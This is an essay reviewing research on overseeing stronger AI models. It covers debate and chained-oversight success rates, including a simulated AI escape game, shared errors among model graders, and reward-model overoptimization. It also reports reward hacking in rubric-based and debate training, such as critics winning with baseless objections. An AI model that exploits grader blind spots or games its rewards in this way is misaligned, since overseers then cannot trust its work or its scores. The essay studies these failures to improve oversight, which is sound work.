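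Engels and colleagues tested models on four games: a debate, the party game Mafia, a search for malicious changes hidden in computer code, and a simulated escape by an AI. More able models judged debates better but were no better at misleading the judge, which is encouraging. In the code game, greater ability helped models more as attackers than as inspectors, though mainly because more of their malicious changes worked, not because they hid them better.

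They also calculated how often a chain of overseers would succeed, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. If a game gives the overseer a 400-point lead at equal ability, and the target is 400 points more able than the overseer, a single step succeeds 50% of the time. With a model halfway between them, each step succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. If the game gives the overseer no lead, adding the halfway model lowers the chance of success from 9% to 6%, because each of the two steps succeeds only 24% of the time.

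For a 400-point difference in general ability and the best number of steps, they estimate that oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the code game and 9.4% in the escape. The debate figure, though the highest, is close to no oversight because a judge who guessed would win half the debates.

The estimates depend on simple games in which researchers told the models to misbehave. A more serious problem is that the formula gives each player a single rating for the whole task. A physicist who oversees a strong model may be much worse than the model at calculation but better at knowing which results her colleagues would believe. Whether she can oversee it depends on which of these skills the decision requires, and a single rating that averages them would not show this.

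### Whether argument can convey what matters to a field

In most of these experiments, a judge could in principle settle the question from stated facts, because a program either fails on an input or does not. The AI criticism of the health-monitoring patch, from Kim, Yoon and colleagues' study of peer review, could be settled the same way. In a debate, one side could quote the line of code that slowed the patch down, and a judge who knew a little programming could confirm that it did.

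The objection about CERN's unpublished values was different, because both debaters would agree that the values were missing and argue about whether that mattered. An outsider would probably side with the debater who appealed to reproducibility, a rule outsiders know, even though the specialist had dismissed the objection.

The other debater could state the field's norm, but that alone would give the judge little reason to believe it. The judge would again be in the position of Goldman's novice with two experts. A debater could do better by citing precedents the judge could look up, such as ten earlier papers from the same experiment that left out the same values. This would work for norms that show in published papers, but badly for a decision to ignore someone, because a paper that physicists read and dismissed can look exactly like one they never saw.

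Researchers who work on these procedures mostly leave such questions aside. Zhang and colleagues designed a protocol in which a person accepts a model's claim only after enough small checks, each with a known chance of exposing a false claim. If a conference schedule has to meet 20 requirements and breaks one, checking a requirement at random will find the problem 5% of the time, and repeating the check raises the chance of finding it. But the protocol covers only statements that are definitely true or false, and statements about how serious a fault is often aren't. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a model in mathematics under a weaker judge. They warn that in subjective fields a model judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from arguments that merely sound plausible. In 2022, Bowman's participants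 had similarly found the model less helpful on questions of interpretation than on questions of fact.

Specialists had almost no part in the three main experiments. Bowman and colleagues used answer keys, Carro and colleagues wrote their own statements and didn't have topic experts check them, and Elasky and colleagues relied on tests and puzzle answers. No specialist said how much a fault mattered in any of the three.

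Researchers could run that experiment with the criticisms that scientists have already rated in Kim and colleagues' study. They would choose criticisms that two scientists had both called correct and equally significant, and ask outsiders to rate them before and after a debate. Some debaters could cite precedents and others could only argue. The outsiders would then rate new criticisms from the same field without a debate. If those ratings also moved closer to the scientists' ratings, the outsiders would have learned something about the field's norms. If only their ratings of the debated criticisms moved closer, they would have accepted the better argument in each case and would need another debate for the next criticism.

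## Shared errors among graders and graders used as training targets

Even if a debate brought a grader's ratings close to those of specialists, the grader would still make some mistakes. Developers could add more graders to catch them, but this would help little if all the graders made the same mistakes. Training a model to score well with the grader would make matters worse, because the model would learn to produce the kind of work that the grader overrates.

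### What a panel of graders is worth

A panel can beat a single grader because its members' errors partly cancel out. Suppose each of n graders gives a score equal to the true quality plus an error. The errors average zero, each has variance σ², and any two have correlation r. The sum of the n errors then has a variance of nσ² from the individual errors plus n(n − 1)rσ² from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the panel's average:

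σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m graders with unrelated errors has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent graders:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five graders whose errors have a correlation (r) of 0.6 are therefore worth m = 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5 independent graders. Adding more of the same kind hardly helps, because m can never exceed 1/r, about 1.7 here. An error that every grader makes by the same amount, such as marking everything half a point too high, does not cancel when their scores are averaged, and r does not reflect it.

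Measured correlations are lower than 0.6 but still greatly reduce the benefit of adding judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 among nine models, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were right on 290 of 1,000 items and wrong on 51. If their errors had been unrelated, all nine would be expected to be wrong on less than one item. If the nine gave the same wrong answer on each of the 51 items, about 15% of their unanimous verdicts were wrong.

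*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly finds that ten models were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. It also warns that counting ten votes on each of 100 pairs of answers as 1,000 separate observations makes the evidence look more certain than it is.

### Models that make the same mistakes

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how similar models' mistakes are. The measure has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but the expected agreement depends on the two models' accuracy, so models don't count as similar just because both are usually right. Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of the questions and they would give the same wrong answer on another 1.3%, for an expected agreement of 65.3%. If they agree on 75%,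 their similarity is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.28. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option.

Nine models, given no answer key, then marked other models' written answers to hard exam questions. They gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. One large Qwen model accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a larger Llama model, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, similarity still correlated with the marks (0.35 to 0.65). Self-preference therefore extends to models with similar weaknesses, so a developer cannot avoid it just by choosing a grader from another company.

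Across 130 models, the more accurate ones also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. This is a problem for oversight because developers usually want the most accurate graders. But the evidence comes from older models and multiple-choice questions, and errors in the answer keys could exaggerate the trend. If a key is wrong, good models will tend to give the same correct answer, which is then counted as a shared mistake. That could also explain some of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong.

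*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) compared agreement among models with agreement between models and experts. Twelve open models compared pairs of replies to hateful posts. Five specialists had already scored the replies. One model, OLMo 2 32B, had an average kappa of 0.39 with the other models but 0.11 with the specialists. When judging which reply made the more coherent argument, it had a kappa of 0.76 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.21 with the specialists.

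The difference was largest on whether a reply was fit to post without editing. On this question, OLMo's kappa never exceeded 0.04 with the specialists but reached 0.75 with another model. Of the four qualities the specialists scored, this one probably depends most on the norms of the field.

The models in this study were also old, and they had to give verdicts without written reasoning. Alali and colleagues inferred the specialists' preferences from scores for single replies, and their comparison does not include how often specialists agreed with one another. When the models scored replies one at a time, the pattern was much weaker, partly because many models gave every reply the same score. Still, a kappa of 0.76 between two models would have been a badly misleading sign that both were right.

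### Mixed panels and human members

Mixing different models has helped little so far. According to *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, changing the model family, the style of the instructions or the random starting point of training does not eliminate shared errors. On one dataset the model family made a clear difference, but ten judges were still worth only 3.36 independent ones. In the clinical study, a jury of models from three developers matched physicians' rankings less well than two of its members each did alone.

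Carro and colleagues found that combining judges' votes after a debate helped human judges but did not significantly help model judges. Discussion among similar judges could do harm, because correct judges in the minority gave up the right answer more often than mistaken judges in the minority adopted it. This pattern reversed in diverse panels, which gives some support for mixing different judges.

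In theory, a human grader could add more than any number of extra models. If an equally accurate person whose errors are unrelated to the models' replaced one of the five graders in the earlier example, the effective number of graders would be about 2.0, above the limit of 1.7 for models alone. The peer-review results are consistent with this, since panels that included people found far more distinct, useful problems than three AIs did.

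Alali and colleagues suggest that people could concentrate on the items models disagree about. This would save specialists' time but miss any mistake that every model makes, so someone would also have to check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts.

### Quality rises, then falls

Optimizing against a grader makes the answers it overrates more common. Suppose 5% of a model's answers have a flaw that leads the grader to score them above all the others. A user who receives one answer has a 5% chance of getting a flawed one. If the model writes 20 answers and the grader picks the best, the chance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Training on the grader's scores has a similar effect because it makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely.

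This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) worked out how the effect grows. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a large reward model, which predicts which answers people prefer, as the standard of true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimized a language model's answers for the smaller models' scores and tracked how the large model scored those answers.

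The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. When the researchers kept the best of n answers, the large model's score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

Here d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the selected answers have moved from the original model's typical output. The constant α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how fast the grader's errors offset that improvement. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. For reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, the formula was R = d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

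True quality peaked higher when the reward model was larger or had more training data. The larger language model did not reach its peak noticeably sooner, which is mildly reassuring, but Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes. They also measured true quality with a model, so the experiment cannot show how fast quality would fall as judged by people. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the same rise and fall appears in training that uses people's preferences directly, without a reward model.

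Random mistakes alone would not normally make quality fall. If a grader's score is quality plus unrelated, normally distributed noise, work with higher scores is still better on average, though by less than the difference in scores. When the noise varies as much as the quality does, half of any gain in score is a gain in quality. Quality falls only if something else is wrong, such as the grader reliably giving high scores to a kind of bad work.

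### Rubrics as rewards

Specialists can try to prevent this by stating exactly what they want. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes a method in which each question has its own checklist, or rubric, a model grader decides which items an answer satisfies, and training rewards the answer accordingly. Two groups at Scale AI have since tested what happens when such training goes on for a long time. Both trained models on machine-generated rubrics for medicine and science, and tested the medical models on questions with rubrics written by physicians.

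*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared a weak and a strong grader by counting how often a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected an item for which the grader had newly given credit. The table shows the results for medicine.

| Training grader | Agreement with panel before training | New credits the panel rejected | Score on physicians' rubrics |
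|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | Rose from 39% to 65% | Peaked, then lost a quarter of its gain |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 15–21% throughout | Still rising at the end |

Training with a stronger grader solved much of the first problem but exposed another. When the three panel models used the rubrics, they preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of the medical questions. When they judged the same answers without rubrics, they preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 points lower for accuracy and 2.91 points lower for conciseness.

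The same three models gave both verdicts, so the reversal must come from the rubrics. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 9% depended on whether the answer was correct or left something out. The physicians' rubrics were better balanced, at 76% and 23%. Mahmoud and colleagues did not ask physicians which whole answers they preferred, and the three models may share a bias against long answers that a doctor would find useful.

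In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked the same divergence over time. The model's medical answers received steadily higher scores from GPT-4o-mini, the grader used in training, reaching 72%. Their scores from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger grader not used in training, peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then fell. A constant difference in strictness could not explain why one score fell while the other rose.

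Their remedy is to leave out a random 30–50% of each rubric at every step, so that no single item always earns a reward. In science, this raised the stronger grader's average score late in training from 50.4% to about 57%. The score still fell 16 to 18 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without the remedy. Randomly dropping items also cannot add criteria that are missing from the rubric.

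### Training through debate

Another remedy is to train a critic along with the model. An early experiment, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), found a small but significant gain in judges' accuracy on questions about a story they could not read. A critic mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions, and Elasky and colleagues, who did not train any models, explain why this matters. Approving a wrong solution teaches a model that bad reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

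Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition mathematics, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. In debate training, the same model also acted as the critic. If a fraction r of the judge's votes accepted a solution, the solver's reward was r and the critic's was 1 − r. With this setup, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the model kept its gains.

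Peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when an answer key provided the reward, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. More importantly, accuracy with the critic did not collapse after its peak. This matters because developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so they don't know when to stop training.

Making the judge weaker sped up the decline, but letting the solver reply to the critic largely offset this effect. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to a faster decline than asking whether a single solution was correct. Telling the critic to be honest made no difference by the end of training, because the reward for winning outweighed the instruction.

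Debate also gives the critic a reason to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, the critic soon won almost every debate, and Kenton and colleagues think this will usually happen unless developers restrict the players. They describe a similar experiment by another group in which solutions became more accurate even as the critic learned to win with baseless objections. It is also unclear how much the critic's training helps. They got no benefit from an untrained critic, but they cite other work in which optimizing the critic added little.

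### Why missing norms matter more in training

A reviewer who misjudges a field norm usually does limited harm. The CERN physicists could ignore GPT-5.2's objection about unpublished values, and another reviewer might not raise it. But if GPT-5.2 were the training grader, the objection could lower the score of every paper that left out such values, and the model being trained would learn to include them whether or not anyone needed them. It would be worse if the grader didn't know that specialists consider a certain shortcut unacceptable, because training would encourage the shortcut if it made results look better.

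The debate experiments suggest that models easily learn to exploit this kind of weakness. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than mathematical ability did. Their explanation is that a judge's errors are much the same from one question to the next, while each question needs different mathematics. A grader that has not learned a norm will likewise make the same error on every paper where the norm applies. A panel may not correct the error if the other models haven't learned the norm either, and a rubric will help only if a specialist included the norm in it.

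A grader's agreement with experts before training is a poor guide to this risk, because training changes the work the grader must judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that how fast a judge's accuracy declines may matter more than its initial accuracy. They could measure the decline because mathematics has answer keys. The medical and science experiments relied instead on stronger models, which may not know the field's norms either. None of these studies had specialists rate whole answers throughout training, so they cannot show whether graders fail first on those norms.

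Such a study would be expensive but feasible. Specialists could rate 100 criticisms at each of 30 points during an AI reviewer's training in about the time the 45 scientists spent rating peer reviews. If the share of correct criticisms held steady while the share of significant ones fell, the reviewer would be learning to exploit gaps in its grader's knowledge of the field's norms.
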